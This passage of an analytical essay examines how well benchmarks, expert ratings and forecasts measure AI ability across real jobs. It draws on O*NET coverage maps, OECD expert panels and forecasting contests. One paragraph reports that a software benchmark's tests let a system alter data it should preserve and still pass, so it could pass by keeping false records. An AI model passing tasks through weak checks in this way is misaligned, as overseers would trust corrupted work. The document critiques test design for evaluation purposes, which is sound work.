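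Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many of the questions include pictures. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, which is better evidence that vision is a particular weakness. An employer might therefore trust a model with typed e-mails but still want to check how it interprets a scanned form or a photograph of a damaged parcel.

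### Matching benchmarks to jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 benchmarks to O*NET to find out which parts of the economy they reach. The benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, for example in a web browser, instead of giving a single answer. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total. To save money, the researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks until further tasks added little variety, which left 10,288.

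They then gave GPT-5 each task along with two outlines of human work based on O*NET, and asked it to pick every entry that matched the task. One outline divides work by field, from broad job families down to occupations and their tasks. The other divides it by activity, such as getting information or working with computers. GPT-5 found a valid match by field for 91% of the tasks and by activity for 96%.

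The researchers checked these matches by hand, but the paper gives two different accounts of the check. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 examples, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Both accounts suggest that roughly one match in ten is debatable, which matters little for a field with thousands of matches but could matter for one with a few dozen.

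Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, though these occupations employ only 7.6% of American workers. Management received 1.4% of the 19,179 examples in the researchers' count, or about 270, and legal work 0.3%, or about 60. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so tasks that software cannot attempt, such as visiting a site or standing up in court, are unlikely to explain why these fields have so few examples.

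The imbalance is partly due to the choice of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues left out tests that need only a single answer, such as legal exam questions, and point out that many neglected fields already have good tests of that kind. The 0.3% figure therefore means that researchers rarely test whether an agent can complete a piece of legal work from start to finish, not that they rarely test AI on law.

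### Why a second map has so many more gaps

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) uses much the same method as Wang and colleagues but seems to show far lower coverage. Mercor reports that 29 benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. Wang and colleagues report that their benchmarks cover 56.5% of fields and 85.4% of activities.

| | Wang and colleagues | Mercor |
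|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 43 | 29, with a limit for each job family |
| Saturated benchmarks | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Needed to count as covered | One matching example | Five prompts that match the same O*NET task |
| Coverage | 56.5% of fields, 85.4% of activities | 23% of occupations, 5% of tasks |

Coverage depends most on the unit counted. Wang and colleagues' outline has 23 job families and 41 detailed activities, and their percentages match 13 of 23 and 35 of 41, so it seems that one matching example anywhere in a job family was enough for the whole family to count. Mercor reports that 16 of its 22 job families (73%) have at least one covered occupation, which is a higher share than Wang and colleagues found, even though Mercor's threshold is stricter. The same Mercor data give 23% by occupation and 5% by task.

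Even in occupations that count as covered, most tasks are untested. The 924 covered tasks are spread over 208 occupations, an average of four to five each, while O*NET lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation.

Mercor's other choices lower its figures. Requiring five prompts sensibly removes tasks that a benchmark touches only in passing, since one question is weak evidence about a whole task. Excluding saturated benchmarks is harder to defend in a map of what is known about AI, because a benchmark on which every model scores 99% is still evidence. Mercor says that counting such benchmarks could overstate coverage, but acknowledges that leaving them out may understate coverage of the easier tasks. It calls its results provisional and warns that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low.

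Mercor also sells AI companies custom evaluations and training data built by experts, and a map full of gaps helps it sell both. Its page claims that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This figure relies on the 29 benchmarks and on a language model's estimates of how workers divide their time, so it is best read as a rough upper limit on the gap.

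The two maps also differ on legal work. In Mercor's count, five of seven legal occupations are covered, one of the highest shares of any family and close to computing's 29 of 36. Wang and colleagues found almost no legal examples. Both can be true, because a few dozen well-chosen prompts can cover five occupations by Mercor's rule and still be a tiny share of all benchmark tasks. Management coverage is low in both maps, with 21 of 56 occupations covered in Mercor's.

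### What a matched task leaves out

When a language model matches a benchmark task to an occupation, it relies on the task's description, but the scoring may check much less than the description covers. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined the 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE, a software benchmark from Mercor. In 13 of them, a system could alter the data it was supposed to preserve and still pass every test.

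In one task, the system has to write a script that uploads a list of users to online storage. Six tests check, for example, that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts that uploaded altered data, and all three passed. Anyone mapping this benchmark would list it as covering record-keeping, although a system could pass by keeping false records. If other benchmarks have similar gaps, even Mercor's 5% is too high.

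Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks also rarely test interaction with other people, though most jobs involve it. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job.

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters by separating technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is when the worker has all the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get that information and authority from other people. In the paper's example, a human resources employee has to work out the official start dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several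 former employees, some of whom contradict each other. Some of the information may also be confidential.

Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six such conditions, including information spread among several people, limits on who may decide, and conflicting interests. Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, claimed to include even one. The conditions that did appear were usually simplified, with authority reduced to a written policy and scattered information to a set of documents to reconcile. Work with colleagues was nearly absent. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which could profit from demand for new tests, but their finding agrees with Wang and colleagues' independent study of a different set of benchmarks.

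If two colleagues settled the important point of an e-mail thread by phone, an assistant summarising the thread for a manager has to notice that something is missing and ask one of them. A benchmark made up of e-mail threads and reference summaries gives the system nobody to ask. A system could get full marks on it and still send the manager a summary that everyone involved knows is wrong.

Putting coworkers back into a benchmark is hard because their behaviour makes the test difficult to repeat fairly. Benchmark builders often have a language model play them instead, but Barres and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether these models behave enough like real people.

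### Why a task has no test

A task may be missing from these maps because it is too easy for AI to be worth testing, too hard, physical, difficult to grade, or of no interest to anyone who pays for benchmarks. What we can infer about AI's ability depends on the reason. If the task is too easy, AI can probably do it already, but if nobody wanted to pay for a test, AI might do it well or badly.

Physical work is the easiest kind to identify. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each O*NET task as digital or physical, and used the labels to show that manual work doesn't explain the gap in benchmark coverage of management. They are more cautious about physical fields. Their collection includes only two benchmarks for physical work, because many robotics tests cover basic movements such as grasping, or set the goal with a picture instead of words, and neither kind is easy to match to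 O*NET. Some of the apparent gap in manual jobs therefore comes from the matching method.

The maps can't separate tasks that are too easy from tasks that are too hard. Mercor excludes saturated benchmarks, so a task that AI solved years ago looks the same as one that nobody has tried to test. Mercor could fix part of this by marking the two differently, but tasks that researchers never tested because they seemed trivial or hopeless would still leave no record. Mercor also divides tasks into those with high and low exposure to AI, using labels from a 2023 study. Those labels are estimates, made more than three years ago, of what AI could help with, so here the map of tests itself depends on judgement.

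Wang and colleagues think that benchmark builders mostly choose fields for convenience, favouring those where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. This would explain why benchmarks cover so much programming and so little management. But neither they nor Mercor measured how hard each O*NET task is to grade, so the explanation fits the pattern but has not been tested against other explanations.

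Difficult grading doesn't always stop people from testing AI, either. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty experts together for two days to grade five systems' answers to just ten problems. The best system solved nine. Managers could in principle grade staffing plans the same way. So the lack of management benchmarks may have as much to do with who is interested in testing AI as with how hard the work is to grade.

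Everyday office tasks raise the same doubt. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used a survey of Danish workers and records of conversations with the chatbot Claude to identify six common uses of AI, among them summarising, reviewing someone's work and organising data. They looked at about 20 benchmarks that AI companies commonly cite and found suitable ones for only four of the six uses. People were already using AI for all six, so the tests aren't missing because the tasks are physical or because no system could attempt them. The study cannot show whether the reason was that the tasks seemed too easy, were awkward to grade or lacked prestige.

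The two maps differ on whether benchmarks concentrate on occupations with large wage bills. Mercor found that a task is more likely to be covered if its occupation has a larger total wage bill, even among tasks with the same exposure label. For instance, lawyers' high-exposure tasks are well covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly are. Wang and colleagues, however, found little testing of management, which has one of the largest wage bills of all. Mercor's result may partly reflect how it selected benchmarks, since it preferred those with economically valuable tasks and limited the number from any one job family.

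Legal secretaries' work is largely digital, and the 2023 labels suggest that AI could help with much of it, so it is probably not beyond current systems. This doesn't show whether AI already does the work well, does it badly, or does it well except for calling the court. To find out, a college that trains legal secretaries would have to run its own tests or ask an expert.

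## Expert ratings of test questions and job tasks

Asking an expert takes less work than building a test, but the answer is only useful if other experts would largely agree with it and it turns out to be right. The OECD examined both conditions between 2016 and 2022, when it had computer scientists rate AI on reading and arithmetic questions for adults, science questions for 15-year-olds and practical tasks from vocational exams.

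### Reading questions

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills has 57 literacy questions, based on texts such as job adverts and e-mails, and 56 numeracy questions. For the 2016 pilot, 11 computer scientists met for two days and judged whether AI could solve each question, answering Yes, Maybe or No. In December 2021 a group of 11, including six from the first group, rated the same questions in percentages in an online survey, then discussed the results for four hours. Both groups had to imagine a research team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test.

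To turn the 2021 ratings into a score, the OECD counted 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, and left out the Maybes and Don't knows. If most of the remaining experts said yes, the question counted as one that AI could solve. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (OECD, 2023) reports that, by this rule, AI could solve 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. The average adult gets about 50% right, and someone at Level 3 on the survey's scale, which 10% of adults exceed, gets about 67%.

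The 80% is the share of questions for which the experts' majority answer was yes, not a mark AI earned on an exam. If six experts said yes to every question and five said no, the majority rule would give AI 100%, although the panel was almost evenly split. The distortion was probably milder in literacy, where on average 78% of the experts who took a side were in the majority.

A rise between 2016 and 2021 is plausible, because large language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared in those years. Five of the six experts who took part both times gave higher ratings the second time, and the majority score for those six rose from 48% to 85%. The OECD calls the rise in the two groups' average ratings significant, but its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.15.

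Elliott found the literacy results reassuring because they fit what had happened in the field. They show that the experts knew about recent developments, but an expert could know that language models had improved greatly and still have no good reason to rate AI at 80% instead of 65%.

### Arithmetic questions

By the same rule, the numeracy score fell by 14 points, to 66%. Elliott calls this result "not plausible", and it is hard to see how AI could have become worse at arithmetic in five years.

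The later figure combines the 11 experts from 2021 with four specialists in mathematical reasoning, whom the OECD added in September 2022 because the first 11 disagreed so much. Of the 15, five gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%. About 13 experts took a side on each question, and the typical majority contained only 62% of them, close to the 61% average that 13 people tossing coins would produce. The optimists said yes to nearly everything and the pessimists said no, so the individual experts weren't guessing. But the two groups were almost equal in size. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) acknowledges that a single vote often decided whether AI was rated as able to solve a question.

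The experts split mainly because they had different systems in mind. The instructions asked them to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, which includes maps, charts, tables and pictures, but some judged each type of question separately. One question shows the logbook of a travelling salesperson and asks how much she can claim for her last trip. The answer is the number of miles times a rate, plus a fixed daily allowance. The optimists argued that a system could learn this from enough similar tables. The pessimists accepted that someone might build a system for this one question, but gave the question a low rating because they doubted that the same system could handle the rest of the test.

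Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, gave AI an average of 70% on numeracy in 2016 and 2% in 2021, explaining that he had imagined a more general system the second time. Of the other five experts who took part in both years, four gave higher ratings in 2021 and one stayed close to 100%. Among all six returning experts, the majority score on Level 3 questions rose from 54% to 93%. The ratings therefore suggest that AI either improved a lot at numeracy or got somewhat worse, depending on which experts are included.

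The experts were also more confident about numeracy, where they disagreed, than about literacy, where they mostly agreed, so their confidence was a poor guide to which ratings to trust. "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up 12% of the numeracy answers and 20% of the literacy answers.

### A new version of the question

The OECD tried to fix this by telling the experts more precisely what to rate. The new instructions described what the numeracy test measures and gave nine sample questions of varying difficulty. Each expert had to describe one AI system that could take the whole test, and then say how likely that system was to answer each question. The OECD also replaced the $1 million budget with the budget of a major commercial project, and let the experts ignore trivial obstacles such as having to click on an answer.

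The four specialists in mathematical reasoning used this version. Their average ratings were closer together, with a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 35 for the first 11 experts. Four people are too few to show that the new wording caused this improvement.

In discussion, the four experts found that they had understood the scope of the task in the same way but had assumed different time frames. The three who gave middling to high ratings expected AI research to move fast enough for a project to succeed within the year allowed for preparation. The one who gave the lowest ratings was judging the techniques that existed that month, but agreed that AI would probably pass within a year. The OECD describes this as "quantitative disagreement, qualitative agreement", since all four held much the same view, that AI could not yet do the numeracy test but soon would.

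The rating scale combined at least three questions: whether someone could build a program for this one problem, whether one program could handle all problems of this kind, and whether such a program already existed. An expert could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the other two. A policy maker would learn more from those three answers than from an average of 50%.

The OECD could remove most of the ambiguity by asking about a named system on a fixed date, but then someone could give that system the test instead of asking experts.

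### Science questions and GPT-3.5

The third set of ratings used 20 published science questions from PISA. Twelve of the project's regular experts rated them and held a meeting. Another 33 people rated them online without contact with each other. Both groups used the new version of the question, and the OECD averaged their ratings instead of counting majorities. The overall average was 61%.

| Difficulty of the question | Average rating, 12 regular experts | Average rating, 33 new raters |
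|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concludes that the two groups gave similar results. Both groups expected AI to do worse on harder questions, but the new raters were less optimistic at every level of difficulty, by up to 11 points.

These ratings are especially useful because researchers later gave 16 of the same questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It answered 12 correctly. Elliott says the experts' ratings "closely match" this performance and concludes that the method gives valid results even though the experts disagree with each other.

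Matching averages would be weak evidence that experts can tell which questions a model will solve. Suppose that, out of ten questions, the experts say yes to questions 1 to 6 and the model solves questions 5 to 10. Both totals are 60%, but the experts are right only about questions 5 and 6, so the two agree on only 20% of the questions, the lowest possible with these totals. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still agree on 52% of the questions on average (0.6 × 0.6 for the shared yeses plus 0.4 × 0.4 for the shared noes). The averages here also don't match closely, since GPT-3.5 solved 75% of its questions and the average confidence on the full set was 61%.

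The OECD also made the comparison question by question, which is more informative. In the results below, an average rating above 50% counts as a yes.

| | GPT-3.5 solved it | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts said yes | 11 | 2 |
| Experts said no | 1 | 2 |

The experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions, only one more than they would have got by predicting that GPT-3.5 would answer every question correctly. They doubted it could answer three of the questions, and it failed two of those. Three questions picked at random would include at least two of the four failures about 14% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of the experts' skill. Also in their favour, all three of their mistakes had ratings near the middle (47%, 55% and 62%), so they were never confidently wrong.

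The two sides of the table also describe different systems. The experts rated an imaginary system that a well-funded team had adapted to the test, while GPT-3.5 was a general model with no such preparation. When GPT-3.5 failed a question that the experts thought solvable, they may still have been right about the system they had imagined. However, the questions had been public for years, so GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them in training.

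With only 16 questions, even quite good judgement is hard to tell from luck. A better check would use a few hundred unpublished questions and ask experts to predict how a particular system will do on them before anyone runs it.

### Agreement on the easiest and hardest questions

Elliott predicted that experts would agree about tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for AI, and disagree about those in between. The adult skills ratings allow a rough check of this prediction, because the OECD reports how often at least two-thirds of the experts who took a side agreed with each other.

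| Difficulty for people | Literacy questions with two-thirds agreement | Numeracy questions with two-thirds agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Level 2 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 21 |
| Level 3 | 20 of 23 | 4 of 20 |
| Level 4 and above | 7 of 12 | 1 of 6 |

If the prediction held, agreement would be high in the top and bottom rows and lower in the middle. In literacy, agreement was high on the easiest questions and declined to its lowest on the hardest. Agreement in the 2016 ratings followed the same pattern in both subjects. In the later numeracy ratings, the experts agreed most often at Level 2 and seldom at either end, almost the reverse of the prediction.

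The check is rough because the levels measure how hard the questions are for people rather than for AI. The experts thought AI could solve about 70% of the hardest literacy questions. They gave one of their lowest ratings to a numeracy question that most adults find easy, about how many bottles are in a picture. Packaging hid many of the bottles, and the experts doubted that a machine would recognise them.

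Sorting the questions by the experts' own ratings wouldn't help either, because arithmetic would then guarantee the predicted result. An average rating of 5% is only possible if nearly everyone answers close to 0%. A proper check requires a measure of difficulty for AI that doesn't come from the raters.

The job tasks give Elliott's prediction more support. Kalamova reports that the tasks' average ratings ran from 10% to 92%. With 12 experts, an average of 10% means that at most one of them could have answered 75% or more. If the experts had split into two camps as they did over numeracy, no task could have had such a low average. So nearly all AI researchers consider some work out of AI's reach, at least when it involves skilled hands. Nobody tested whether they were right.

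The evidence gives less support to the other half of the prediction, that experts disagree most about active research. In 2021 language was the busiest area of AI research, yet the experts agreed about the literacy questions. They told the OECD that these questions resembled existing benchmarks, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The experts disagreed much more about the numeracy questions, which mix arithmetic with everyday pictures and tables and had attracted much less research. The OECD concludes that expert ratings work better in established areas of AI research.

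Numeracy also had the more confusing instructions and the more varied questions, so lack of research may not be the main cause. The OECD suggests an explanation closer to Elliott's. In 2016 there was little work on mathematical reasoning with language models, and the experts were unsure but mostly agreed. By 2021 there were more results to know about, and the experts disagreed more. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known, and two subjects and two dates are too few to choose between them.

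If the first account is right, experts are less useful for filling the gaps between tests, because they would be most reliable where benchmarks already exist and least reliable where an official has no other evidence. Elliott trusted the literacy ratings because they fit the known progress in language, and distrusted the numeracy ratings because they didn't fit. That was reasonable, but ratings can only be checked this way where there is independent evidence of progress.

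### Tasks from other people's jobs

Test questions contain everything a candidate needs to know, which job tasks often don't. In July 2022, 12 experts rated 13 tasks from nine German and American exams for six occupations, including nursing, metalwork and cosmetology. A majority thought AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five others. There was no majority on the remaining four, which included one of the office assistant's tasks. Kalamova writes of "full consensus" on the nine tasks with a majority, but the rule required only seven of the 12 experts to agree.

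The experts knew a lot about AI but often very little about the jobs. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify whether the part belonged to a cup or a car. Another was to give a client a perm, but the description left out the type of hair, which affects how long the chemicals have to stay on. Some experts searched the internet to learn what the work involved. Even the robotics specialists had trouble matching robots to metalwork and cosmetology tasks they had never seen anyone do.

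Someone who doesn't know a job is likely to miss what makes it difficult. Most of the tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The experts gave AI 35% on a briefly described manicure and 19% on a perm, which came with detailed instructions. Kalamova points out that a manicure may really be easier for a robot, and safer. But a short description may also make a task look simple by leaving out the awkward parts.

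The first survey also listed the steps a person would take and asked which of them AI could do independently. The experts liked this because they could say exactly where AI would fail. But doing the steps separately is easier than doing the whole task, since a mistake at one step can spoil everything after it. An expert could therefore correctly judge that AI can do every step but not the whole task. For example, if a task has five steps and a robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it will complete all five only 59% of the time, assuming the failures are independent.

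In September 2022 the OECD tried a second format with nine of the tasks. It thought AI researchers would find it easier to judge capabilities than jobs they didn't know. For each task, the experts rated AI on a selection of 18 capabilities, such as understanding language or fine motor skills, taken from a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute. They also rated how much of each capability a human worker would need. AI scored a point whenever its rating met or exceeded the human requirement, and the task's score was the percentage of possible points that AI earned.

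That way of scoring treats every capability as equally important. Suppose moving a paralysed patient takes four capabilities, and AI has enough of three of them but cannot lift a person safely. The task would score 75%, although no hospital could use the system for it. The experts also found the scale confusing, because they couldn't tell what "human-level" meant or whether they were rating AI's ability in general or only in that job. Some tasks kept roughly the same scores as in the first survey, while among the others some rose and some fell. Elliott calls the exercise only a partial success, though the experts found it helpful to think in terms of separate capabilities.

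### Discussing and averaging

The OECD's surveys are examples of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe two basic ways of combining them. The experts can talk until they reach a shared view, or they can answer separately and have their answers averaged.

Discussion lets experts share what they know. This matters in AI because no researcher can follow every result, and one expert may have read the paper that settles a question. But the group may follow its most forceful member, or people may keep unpopular doubts to themselves. Averaging separate ratings avoids these problems, though it gives an expert who has read the paper no more weight than one who hasn't.

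According to Khodyakov's *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to obtain a reliable consensus of experts. Participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, sometimes for several rounds.

The OECD used a modified version in which the experts completed a survey, met to discuss it, and could then change their ratings. In the adult skills study, none of the first 11 experts changed theirs, even though some said during the meeting that they now saw a question differently. Baret and colleagues think this was partly because the survey was so long. The published percentages therefore show what the experts thought before they heard each other's arguments. Anything they learned from the discussion is in the OECD's written account of the meetings.

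Organisers can also give some experts more weight. In the classical method, they first ask questions whose answers they already know, and experts who do well on these count for more in the final average. The OECD did not try this. Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that experts may resent the procedure. For AI, though, suitable questions would be easy to find. An organiser could take 50 sets of e-mails that a system has already summarised and ask each expert which of the summaries passed. Nobody knows whether an expert who is good at this would also be good at judging tasks that no system has attempted.

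Adding more experts helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. AI researchers read the same papers and hear about the same impressive demonstrations, so a widely discussed but misleading result will bias many of their judgements in the same direction.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let σ (sigma) be the typical size of one expert's error and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two experts' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If k experts each give a rating, the variance of their average, which is the square of its typical error, is:

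variance = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Each expert's error can be split into a part that all the experts share, with variance ρσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over k experts divides the variance of the personal part by k, because personal errors tend to cancel out, but leaves the shared part unchanged.

Suppose a single expert is typically off by 25 percentage points and the correlation is 0.3. These values are illustrative, since the OECD had no way to measure either.

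| Number of experts | Typical error if mistakes are unrelated | Typical error if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 25 points |
| 4 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| 11 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| 33 | 4.4 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 13.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, going from 11 experts to 33 reduces the error of their average rating by less than one point, and no number of experts can bring it below 13.7 points. This supports the OECD's decision to keep using small groups. It also means that a large survey of AI researchers is not necessarily precise just because thousands of people answered it.

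The shared part of the error can be found only by comparing the ratings with what AI systems actually do. If all the experts are 14 points too optimistic, that doesn't make their ratings differ from each other. Those differences come only from the personal part, which in this example would give a standard deviation of about 21 points. That is within the range the OECD observed, from 14.5 points in the survey where experts agreed most to 35 in the first round of numeracy.

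For the same reason, the similar results from the two groups who rated the science questions are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that the dozen regular experts weren't alone in their views, but not that those views were correct. The groups also weren't very independent. The regular experts had recommended 119 of the roughly 170 researchers the OECD approached for the larger survey, and people tend to recommend colleagues who work on similar things.

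### Who counts as an expert

Fifteen of the 33 people in that larger survey were graduate students, as the OECD had trouble getting more senior people to finish it. It tested different rewards on researchers who replied to its first e-mail. More than half of those offered €800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Baret and colleagues report that researchers in industry often declined because of business secrecy. This gap is serious because the people who know most about the newest systems tend to work at the companies that build them.

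A student who uses the latest models every day might well judge them better than a professor who works on something else. The OECD's results are inconclusive. Its four specialists in mathematical reasoning found numeracy easier to rate than the first 11 experts had, but the two groups' majority scores were similar. The four robotics specialists who rated job tasks were more optimistic than the other eight experts, but Kalamova cautions that with so few people the difference may be due to chance.

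There is a good case for asking workers to rate the tasks they do. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate particular tasks, and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, about 18 per task (ILO, 2025). It then compared these with the views of a smaller group of international experts, gathered through a survey and several rounds of Delphi-style discussion.

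Workers know about the awkward parts of a job that the OECD's computer scientists had to look up. A legal secretary knows which documents arrive incomplete and when to ring the court. But a secretary who has only tried a free chatbot may know little about what the best systems can do, and someone whose job is at stake may not judge its difficulty impartially. Still, workers probably make different mistakes from AI researchers. The formula gives a practical reason to include both, since a mixed group will have a lower ρ than a group who all read the same papers.

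Expert elicitation is slow too. Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026), of the polling company Ipsos, worked from November 2023 to March 2025 on a Delphi study for the UK government about how AI will affect the skills people need. The government published it in January 2026. The OECD's experts rated the job tasks in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. By the time the OECD published the ratings in 2023, the experts had told it that the new chatbot could handle some of the language tasks they had doubted AI could do.

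## Expert predictions checked against results

After ChatGPT came out, the OECD's experts changed their minds about some language tasks. Either they had misjudged what AI could do in the summer of 2022, or they had judged it correctly and AI then improved. Only the first would be a mistake, because the OECD had asked them only about AI's abilities at the time.

A forecast of what AI will do by some later date depends on what AI can do now, how fast it will improve, and whether anyone will run the test and publish the result. A wrong forecast doesn't show which of these the expert misjudged, but the timing of the result can help. If AI reaches a level within three months that an expert expected in five years, the expert probably also misjudged what AI could already do, since three months is little time for it to improve.

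*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey of machine-learning researchers that the research project AI Impacts ran in mid-2022. The researchers expected it to take years before AI could write a high school history essay, or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT, which could write a passable essay, came out within months. Most of the techniques behind it already existed at the time of the survey, so many respondents probably underestimated what existing technology could do.

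### Scoring a probability

Experts often forecast in probabilities, and a single result can't show that a forecast of 20% was wrong, because events with a 20% chance do happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

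Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they actually believe. If the forecast is p and the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second is due to chance and doesn't depend on the forecast. For an event with a 20% chance, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, a forecast of 0% scores 0.20 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. These differences are small compared with the effect of luck on a single 20% forecast, which scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so it takes many events to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

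### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of how well AI would do on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) both underestimated progress, with results at the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year the specialists' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The two accounts may be comparing different groups or years, so it is unclear which group was more accurate.

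In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the contest's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four were about AI performance on MATH, the MMLU exam questions, the QuALITY reading test and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The Brier scores are calculated from those probabilities, treating each result as one yes-or-no event.

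| Result | AI specialists | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The specialists average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, so both did much worse on these questions than someone who answered 50% to everything.

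Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that such rules do well here because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

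Specialists predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but their advantage may owe as much to optimism about their own subject as to knowledge of it. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and on climate technology they were less accurate. Specialists expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists also made the larger error about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

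The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the institute asked them to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, five years early.

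The hard set contained only 15 problems, so a difference of a few problems made that error look enormous. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so AI models were collectively a little more capable than the best single score suggested. Even so, the experts expected the best score to rise by about one problem in the following year, and it rose by four almost at once. They had probably misjudged what models could already do as well as how fast they would improve.

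A forecast about METR's time horizons had a similar result. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked what length of task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, and it reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

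One group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at 421 people who took a survey by the online publication AI Digest in early 2025. These are their median forecasts for the best scores at the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
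| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were somewhat off, in opposite directions, and only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong. About 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That belief doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because those who held it forecast no better than those who didn't. Some respondents also had an advantage on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the record from 2% to 24% and the organisers added that figure to the survey a few weeks after it opened.

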